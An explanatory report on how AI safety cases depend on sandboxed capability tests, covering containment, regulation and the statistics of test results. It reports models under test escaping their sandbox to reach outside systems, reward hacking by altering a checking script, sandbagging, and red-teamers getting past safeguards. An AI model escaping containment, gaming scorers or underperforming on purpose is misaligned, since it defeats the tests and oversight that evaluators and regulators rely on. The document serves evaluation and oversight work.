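# Safety cases that rest on sandboxed AI evaluations, and how to revise them when containment fails

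## What a safety case and an evaluation sandbox are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An evaluation sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which evaluators test an AI model so that its actions cannot reach outside systems. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models in sandboxes for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They then use the results to argue to regulators and customers that a model is safe enough to release. In 2026, models reached real systems from several of these sandboxes, and the people who rely on such arguments had to work out which results still held.

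### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers were writing safety cases decades before AI developers took them up. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally demonstrated that a product was safe by showing that it followed set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and the safety case emerged as the alternative. Under this approach, reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until its developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. The aviation, defence and autonomous vehicle industries now use safety cases too.

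Most AI writers borrow their definition of a safety case from a British Ministry of Defence standard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reproduces this definition. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and it covers one application in one environment. A safety case for a chatbot therefore does not carry over to the same model when it controls a company's servers.

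Buhl and colleagues sketch what such a document could look like for a model open to anyone with a free online account. Its main claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The supporting argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause harm on that scale, and this is broken down into a set of capability "red lines" that the model does not cross. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside testers and the record of how experts chose the red lines. A statement of scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and better software around the model. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch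 as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

A safety case differs from a folder of test reports because it has to include an argument for why the evidence is enough. A system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, may contain much of the same evidence without that argument.

AI researchers took up the idea in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out four kinds of argument that a developer could use. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do it and points to outside measures that prevent it. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's consistent good behaviour, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned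 credibility. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments and move to the others as models improved. AISI likewise said that tests of ability were sufficient evidence for the models of 2024, which lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks, but that stronger models might need something else. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written versions of the safety case into their plans for more capable models.

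Safety engineers have reservations about AI safety cases. In their field, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers usually produce the case when the model is finished, and call the model safe because their own tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. Traditional safety cases have weaknesses too. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and critics have long complained that a poor one gives false assurance. But the objection matters for what follows, because a case that rests mainly on late tests has little other support if something goes wrong with those tests.

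Assurance specialists call a reason for doubt a defeater. A defeater can apply to a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, and the evidence is that it failed a set of practice tasks. If a user later gets the released model to break into such a network, the claim is false. If a broken tool caused the failures, the evidence is unreliable. If the tasks measured the wrong skill, the claim does not follow from the results, even though they are accurate.

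### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In a common cyber version, evaluators hide a string of text on a practice computer, and the model passes if it breaks in and returns the string. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) stresses that the score depends not only on the model but also on the software around it, the choice of tasks and the amount of elicitation.

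Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. For example, they might train the model further on worked solutions before concluding that it cannot do a task. Too little effort makes a capable model look harmless, and outsiders can seldom judge how hard the evaluators tried. Angulo and colleagues audited model documentation and evaluation papers and found that 13% of documents reported the elicitation budget. Their two coders often disagreed on how to classify documents, so the figure is rough, but it would have to be very wrong for such reporting to be common.

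In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system do harm or fail. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a team at AISI that took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtain hacking tips.

Scores can also mislead because of how the model earned them. Reward hacking is getting a good score by a route the test's designers did not intend. For example, a model told to repair a faulty program might alter the script that checks the repair. A contaminated run is a test run in which outside information or help may have affected the result, as when a model with web access finds the answers online. The two can overlap, since looking up an answer is also an unintended route to a good score. Angulo and colleagues distinguish them by asking whether the model gained information about the answer or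 changed what the scorer did with an answer already fixed. The first case calls for isolation and a review of the transcript, and the second for better scoring.

They also conclude that this kind of contamination is specific to one run of one model in one environment. The test's writers cannot certify in advance that every later run will be clean, so evaluators have to check the runs behind each score they publish.

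### Why developers switch safeguards off

Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and when a model declines to write an attack program, the evaluator records a failure whether or not the model could have written one. This matters because red teams have shown that safeguards can fail, and a thief who copied the model, or a customer with permission to retrain it, could remove them entirely. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask what users and models could achieve if the model were unrestricted, for instance after its developer had published it for anyone to download.

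*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of an argument from a model's intrinsic limits. The first is that a system cannot cause serious harm however people modify or use it, and the second is that its training makes it refuse forbidden instructions across the tested scenarios. Only the first is an inability claim. A test with the safeguards on can support the second but provides almost no evidence for the first.

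Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of AI models to learn what the models might do in the wrong hands, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports. *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) addresses the same practice in its guidance for organisations that test AI for cyber abilities. Many of these tests involve agents, which are models with software tools that let them run programs and operate computers as well as write text. An agent under test may have working passwords, a network connection and an instruction to break into something.

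Once the model's refusals have been removed, its environment has to limit what it can do. Instructing the model to stay within the exercise is a weak substitute. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control at all, arguing that a test's integrity cannot depend on whether the model being tested obeys.

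Evaluators need containment, which means that nothing a model does in a test affects, or draws on, anything outside the permitted environment. Outward containment protects other people's computers, and inward containment protects the test result, because a model that gets help from outside no longer shows what it can do alone. A containment assumption is a statement about isolation that must be true for a test result to support a claim, such as that the model had no internet access during the run. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) includes containment among six kinds of assumption needed to draw any conclusion about the released system from a sandbox's records.

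*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards body NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, uses a related term. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the agencies' label for such systems). This is narrower than a loss of containment. For example, if operators leave a website reachable by mistake and a model reads a test answer there, the run is contaminated, though the agent may have broken no rule.

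### The parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues define an AI sandbox as a controlled environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. Their formal definition has eight parts: the AI system that evaluators are testing, the surroundings it acts in, the boundary, the inputs that experimenters can vary, the monitors, the means of intervention, the preserved records and the risk that remains despite the controls. In a test of a language model, most of this is ordinary computing equipment.

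The model usually runs on separate servers, and the sandbox holds the workspace where its commands take effect, which is a container or a virtual machine. A container isolates a program and its files but shares the core of the host computer's operating system, so its isolation depends partly on how the operators have set up the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the operating system, so it separates the model's commands from the host more strongly.

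The network boundary surrounds the workspace and determines which other computers the model can reach. The American guidance, as summarized in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, calls for a strict allowlist, which blocks all but approved destinations, and a monitored gateway that all traffic must pass through. Some evaluators have left the boundary partly open on purpose. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute gave agents internet access in cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, then tightened the controls after an incident. A sealed environment is safer but less like the world that the safety case describes.

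Few tests can run in a sandbox that contains only the model. A test may need software packages for the model to install, practice machines for it to attack and a program to score its work, which operators provide as supporting services. These services are easy to overlook when describing the sandbox, but every connection to one is a possible way across the boundary. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that combining tools can close a gap in the evidence while opening a new path for commands or data.

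Logs record the model's commands, the network traffic and the exact configuration of the environment. Angulo and colleagues want a record of the boundary that is separate from the model's transcript. If a model has crossed the boundary, its transcript is poor evidence that the boundary held.

The stop mechanism lets operators halt a run and cut off the environment. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test emergency shutdown procedures and issue short-lived passwords and keys that staff can quickly revoke. A stop mechanism is of little use if nobody is watching the run. AISI added real-time monitoring of its evaluations before it resumed most of its testing in autumn 2026.

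Sometimes the developer owns none of this equipment. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that designs, hosts or runs tests for a developer. Irregular, a security company, has done so for OpenAI, and AISI tests models from several developers. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that the buyer relies on infrastructure it often cannot inspect. The developer may then sign a safety case whose containment assumptions only an outside organisation can check.

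A regulatory sandbox, unlike an evaluation sandbox, is a legal scheme under which a regulator lets firms try out a product for a limited time under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one, and the European Union's AI Act provides for others. Such a scheme sets out who may test what, and on what conditions, but it need not involve technical isolation. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation in one for technical validation or certification. In the chapters that follow, "sandbox" on its own means the computing environment.

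Testing a model for dangerous abilities is itself hazardous, because it involves putting a capable model near realistic targets with its safeguards off and instructing it to succeed. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the public accounts of that summer's incidents, concluded that the test environment should be analysed as one of the threats. The public record is too thin to show how often containment fails, and the review does not attempt an estimate. But a single failure can undermine a safety case if it happens during a test the case relies on. The developer claims that the model is safe based on a score, and that score measures what the developer takes it to measure only if the isolation held during the test.

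## Where regulators and customers meet sandboxed test results

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a practice copy of a company's network. Staff run the exercise 100 times in a sandbox, with the model's refusals removed, and the model never takes control of the network. Few people outside the developer will read the logs. Regulators and customers get documents that staff write from the logs, and most of these documents omit the details needed to judge whether the sandbox contained the model.

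Before writing any of them, the developer compares the result with a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI safety laws, sorts cyber abilities into three tiers. A model in the top tier can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Before release, OpenAI runs tests that measure such abilities indirectly. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so staff also weigh expert red-teaming and outside tests. The decision is a judgement on all the evidence, including how robust the test methods were. In the example, the developer would reduce the 100 logs to one sentence placing the model below the top tier. Judging robustness would include checking whether those runs were isolated, but the framework does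 not list this check as a step.

### Three documents in California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to produce three kinds of document about catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision can count.

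The frontier AI framework describes how the company manages these risks across all its frontier models. The company publishes it online, reviews it every year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Since the framework describes procedures, the example result would not appear in it.

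The result would appear in the transparency report, which the developer publishes before or when it deploys a new model. Every frontier developer has to state basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can meet this requirement without saying where the tests ran. It may also redact text to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it generally has to describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. A detailed description of a sandbox would be an obvious candidate for redaction.

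The third document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer sends it to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a customer cannot obtain them through a records request.

None of the three has to contain evidence that a test environment was isolated. The Act bears on isolation indirectly, because a large developer has to comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Either breach carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. A promise in the framework to isolate every dangerous test is therefore enforceable, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague or leave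 the subject out. The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a developer that published a test result before it had any reason to suspect a leak.

### The European model report

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU market. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers may choose another way, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the rules.

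A developer that signs the Code gives a model report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the developer sends an interim version without delay. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

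In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also provide all relevant evaluation results, describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. The AI Office would therefore see much more of the example than a reader in California, including the design of the exercise and some of the transcripts.

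Five transcripts are a weak check on isolation. If the sandbox leaked in one of 100 runs, a random sample of five would include that run 5% of the time. If it leaked in ten runs, the sample would include at least one of them about 42% of the time. The Code also requires developers to provide any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but this helps only if they have noticed the leak. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and it would have good reason to do so when a claim rests on a few sandboxed tests.

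The Code comes closest to requiring evidence of isolation in its rules on scientific rigour. Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that their results are accurate in the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Samwald and colleagues list ways to demonstrate this, such as disclosing the environment's parameters, inspecting transcripts in detail and controlling for outside influences. Evaluations also need external validity, meaning that their results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A leaking sandbox is a methodological flaw, so a careful developer would include evidence that the boundary held. But the lists give only examples, and they don't include isolation from outside systems.

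An appendix on security does mention sandboxes, as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights out of the company's storage. The developer has to describe its security measures in the model report, so the AI Office may well read about sandboxes there. That description cannot replace evidence about a test, because a sandbox could keep the weights safe and still let the model look up answers online.

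### New York and the federal review

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Its wording on internal use is nearly identical to California's, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Developers will have to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to review their mitigations before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in the state laws requires safety practices to meet a minimum standard of quality, which means there is none for isolation either. However, New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which could in theory specify what developers' reports must contain.

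Under the federal process, unlike the state laws, government staff do the testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions must not be read as a mandatory licence.

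A developer that takes part does not have to file a safety argument, and the result of its own 100 runs might never reach the government. The agencies would rely on their own result, which depends on its own assumptions about containment. The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and measures against cyber and insider threats, but it does not mention isolating the benchmark runs. If a model got outside help during a classified test, the government could designate it wrongly, and the developer might struggle to find out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers may learn little about how the government evaluates their models and have limited means to challenge a designation.

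The review may not be entirely voluntary in practice. According to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*, the White House let OpenAI offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved partners for the first twelve days after its release. In June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to suspend access to two Anthropic models. A developer that declines the review knows that the government has other ways to delay a release.

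### How two developers handle the overlap

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the fuller safety framework under the EU Code. OpenAI also treats the European model report and the Californian transparency report as the same thing, and publishes further details in system cards. This avoids duplication, but the legal minimums differ greatly. California accepts summaries, while the Code requires a justification, full results and samples. Readers can't tell from a document's name alone which of these it contains.

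OpenAI mentions sandboxing once in its framework, in a table of security measures. It says it runs models in sandboxes and restricts their outgoing connections by default. As in the Code, this is a defence against insider threats, and OpenAI does not connect it to the reliability of test scores. The words "by default" leave room for exceptions, which some tests need. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, so a failed sandbox could in principle put the company in breach of this commitment, though the wording is general enough for its lawyers to dispute that.

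In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published that month, describes a system for evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of a model. It sorts a model's abilities into tiers, much as OpenAI's framework does, and covers the protection of model weights.

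Anthropic keeps this legal document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and reflects what the company considers best practice. SB 53 requires the company to comply with the legal document, but not with a containment commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its Preparedness Framework, which can go beyond legal requirements.

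### What a system card tells a buyer

A business that buys access to a model usually has to rely on the system card. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in the card, so the same text may serve as a legal disclosure and reassure customers.

In the running example, the card might state that the model could not break into a well-defended network without human help. This statement rests on 100 runs in a sandbox, although it reads like a fact about the model. The runs support it only if the practice network was realistic, the evaluators brought out the model's best performance and the score captured everything relevant the model did.

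Containment bears on the last condition. Suppose the model had reached a real company's systems in one of the 100 runs, as OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's in July 2026. The score would still be zero, because the model never took control of the practice network. But it would have broken into a real network, and if that network was well defended, the sentence in the card would be false. The network boundary records could show the break-in, but a buyer does not get them with the card.

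A leak can also make a model look better than it is. If a model card reports that the model solved 60% of a set of security problems, but the model found some of the answers online, a customer who bought it to protect a network would get a weaker tool than expected.

The card describes the model in general, so it contains no argument about the safety of connecting the model to a hospital's patient records. The version tested also matters, because a low score from a model with its safeguards off does not show how reliably the product on sale refuses harmful requests.

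Buyers can ask which tests support an important claim, who hosted them and whether anyone checked the boundary records for every run. They can also ask whether the developer will tell them if a result later proves unsound. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way to contact them, but not to answer questions like these. A buyer who needs the answers should get them written into the contract.

### Which documents amount to a safety case

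The table shows how much of a safety case's claim, argument and evidence each document must contain when a large developer writes it, or when the government runs the review.

| Document | Claim about a particular model | Argument | Test evidence | Evidence of isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California framework | None | None | None | Not required |
| California transparency report | Results of risk assessments | Not required | Summaries | Not required |
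| California internal-use summary | Summary of any risk assessment | Not required | Not specified | Not required |
| EU model report | The risks are acceptable | Detailed justification | All relevant results, with samples | Implied by the rules on validity |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Whether the model is a "covered frontier model" | Not required | Classified benchmark | Not mentioned |
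| System card | Up to the developer, unless it doubles as the transparency report | Not required | Up to the developer, with the same exception | Not required |

Only the EU model report has to include all the main parts of a safety case. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office. That describes the evidence fairly but omits the justification and the conditions under which it would fail. If a developer listed a breach of the test sandbox among those conditions, the AI Office would know in advance that a breach should reopen the case. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how good a particular report's argument is, because the Code requires at most a public summary.

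The other documents contain parts of a safety case. California's framework gives the rules for making a decision, the transparency report gives the outcome but not the reasoning behind it, and a system card may add a good deal of evidence. A reviewer who tried to build a safety case from these public documents would have to supply most of the argument, and might find nothing in them to support the case's containment assumptions.

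### The gap for unreleased models

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for any purpose other than mainly development or evaluation. A model could therefore spend months in a third-party evaluator's sandbox before any transparency report is due. The EU model report is also tied to the date the model goes on the market. Before then, the Code requires developers to run lighter tests throughout development and protect unreleased weights, but a model that never goes on the market does not get a report of its own.

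OpenAI applies its framework to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The federal review can include models still in development, but its access period leads up to a planned release to trusted partners, so a model with no planned release does not fit the timetable.

The July incident fell largely into this gap. Transformer reports that it involved versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and what OpenAI called "an even more capable pre-release model". The public had access to neither. The stronger model may not have been purely internal, since "pre-release" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to release it in some form. But SB 53 required no transparency report on it as long as OpenAI had not deployed it.

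GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case because OpenAI had already launched a version with safeguards. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a European report on the product should also address the risks of the version with reduced safeguards.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. Rules that start at release do little to protect bystanders during testing.

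In California, the main regular filing on an unreleased model is a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use. Transformer reports that a single AI science advisor at the Office of Emergency Services reviews these summaries, and that the law sets no minimum content for them. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) notes that an earlier draft of the law required companies to publish internal-use assessments, but companies opposed the requirement and it was dropped during negotiations. Companies must also report incidents, but the threshold is high, and the July breach may not have met it.

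The gap also affects people who rely on released models, because a developer may test released and unreleased models in the same sandbox. If a stronger, unreleased model gets out, earlier tests of the released model in that sandbox need to be reviewed. A customer reading the released model's system card could not know this unless the developer disclosed the failure.

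## How test results become a claim that a model is safe enough

M, the model in the running example, never took control of the practice network in 100 runs. Its developer wants to claim that M cannot complete a multi-step network attack unaided. Inferring this from the result takes several steps, most of which depend on things the 100 runs did not test.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out these steps for cyber risk in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They offer their template for an inability claim as a proof of concept and warn that parts of the argument could prove false for a real model. AISI, whose staff helped write the paper, adds that a full safety case would also need arguments about the organisation, such as whether its staff have the right training.

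The template gets from a broad claim to a test result in two ways. Decomposition divides a claim into narrower ones, which works only if together they cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar. For example, "M is bad at attacking networks" becomes "M fails to take over a practice network", which helps only if the second claim is good evidence for the first. Goemans and colleagues write these conditions into the safety case as separate claims, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

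### From the top claim to a practice network

The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Buhl and colleagues put a number on unacceptable risk in their earlier sketch. Goemans and colleagues do not, arguing that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI and that tying test scores to one would suggest false precision. Without a number, "unacceptable" remains open to interpretation. Someone outside the safety case also has to decide how much risk the model's benefits justify.

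The next step separates conventional attacks, which developers can list and test for, from novel ones, which nobody has thought of yet. Because developers can't test for novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur faster than the developer can respond and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Even an inability case therefore depends partly on what the developer does after release.

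For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, a technically skilled person with little security knowledge uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The AI fails the test if it raises this person to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), threat modelling usually starts from the most severe outcomes and then sets out the tools, skills and resources an attack would require.

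Goemans and colleagues tell developers to test at least the easiest routes to unacceptable harm. If a model can't manage those, it presumably can't manage harder ones. This saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that people can tell which routes will be easy for a model. AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard.

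In the risk model for M, an attacker gives M access to one computer on a company's network and tells it to take over the rest without help from a skilled human. Leaving out skilled humans simplifies the safety case, because the developer does not have to measure how much M helps people of different abilities. It also narrows the claim, because M might help a person finish an attack that it could not finish alone.

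The practice network is a proxy task, which evaluators can run safely in place of the real attack. It is adequate if a model that fails it would also fail the real attack. Evidence for this can come from experts or from experiments in which people of known skill attempt the same task. One defeater that Goemans and colleagues list is that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks the model does badly on. They suggest having outsiders review the choice of tasks.

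Good proxies are hard to find even without such pressure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an analysis of an inability argument from Google DeepMind about stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). The analysis found that the proxy tasks gave "only weak confirmation" of the stronger claims that the model was not capable enough in these areas to matter in actual use.

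### The test setting and elicitation

Evaluators also have to decide what tools, computing budget and human help the model gets. They often measure the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares them over time, and says that this understates what they can do. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks. A model's failure at the lower limit is weak evidence that it would also fail for an attacker who can pay for the higher one.

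The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues accept a limited effort for an unskilled attacker. For a sophisticated one, they want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, the fine-tuning and the software around the model until further work brings little gain. A government might still get more out of the model, because it may have private collections of software flaws to train it on. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for that possibility.

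The margin may have to be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. After another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a claim about misuse holds only if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. They think this is possible in principle, because evaluators, unlike attackers, can use versions of the model without safeguards. Evaluators would lose that advantage if someone stole the model's weights. M's safety case therefore depends on how well the developer protects the weights, which the 100 runs did not test.

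The evaluators also need to know that M was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in the test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in models at the time, and proposed further training on worked solutions to expose hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart reply that this fails for attacks no human has discovered, since there are no solutions to train on.

Later evidence makes sandbagging harder to dismiss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately do badly on it, but recognising a test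 does not show that it will do so, and Apollo was not measuring hacking ability.

### The claim tree for model M

The table applies the template to M. Claims 1 and 2 together support the top claim, and claims 3 to 7 support claim 1.

| Claim | Evidence | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** Releasing M creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks that M carries out alone | Claims 1 and 2 | M causes serious damage after release |
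| **1. Inability:** M cannot complete a multi-step network attack unaided | Claims 3 to 7 | A user gets M to complete one |
| **2. Risk model:** Anything easier that M could do alone would not cause unacceptable harm | Expert threat analysis | Experts overlooked a simpler attack |
| **3. Proxy task:** A model that could take over a real company network could also take over the practice one | Expert review, and results from skilled people or stronger models | The practice network needs a rare skill that real attacks do not |
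| **4. Setting:** M had the tools and computing budget that an attacker would give it | Test configuration | Attackers can afford ten times the budget |
| **5. Elicitation:** Evaluators brought out M's best performance, and M did not hold back | Records of prompts, software and extra training | Better software lets M succeed |
| **6. Result:** M took control in none of 100 separate attempts | Scores and transcripts | Evaluators missed a success |
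| **7. Valid runs:** The scoring worked, and M stayed inside the permitted environment and got no help from outside it | Independent review and boundary records | The sandbox leaked |

If any of claims 3 to 7 fails, for instance because the sandbox leaked, claim 1 loses support, though it may still be true.

Goemans and colleagues point out that their template treats each claim as true or false, whereas developers would have varying degrees of confidence. Suppose the developer is 90% sure of each of claims 3 to 7, and the doubts are unrelated. The chance that all five hold is about 59%, so a reviewer who found each claim convincing could still be wrong to accept the whole argument.

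### What zero successes prove

Only claim 6 comes directly from the scores. Let p be M's true chance of success in one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set this chance to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26%, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 20. If it fails all 100 attempts, the bound is 3%. For more than a few dozen attempts, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

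The developer can say that M's success rate on the practice network is probably no higher than 3%. This does not show that M cannot succeed, because an attacker can try again. At a 3% success rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attackers may succeed less often, since failed attempts can alert a network's defenders.

The formula also works only if the attempts are separate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt, not 100. A new attempt must start from the beginning and share nothing with earlier ones.

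All of M's runs used one practice network, so the 3% bound applies only to that network. Testing on several would give better evidence about company networks in general, but attempts on the same network would tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts on each network and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With ten attempts on each of ten networks and a ρ of 0.1, the 100 attempts count as about 53 independent ones, which raises the bound from 3% to about 5.5%. Kaur treats this kind of adjustment as a rough guide.

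A run of failures means little if a dangerous model would have failed too. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a reference model that evaluators know has the ability being tested. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 90% of attempts and an acceptable one in 10%. The acceptable model is then nine times as likely to fail a given attempt. If both succeed equally often, a failure provides no evidence about which kind of model is being tested. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often they succeed.

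### A network attack that a model completed

AISI has run a test much like M's on real models. Its cyber range "The Last Ones", a practice network, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from the first survey to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

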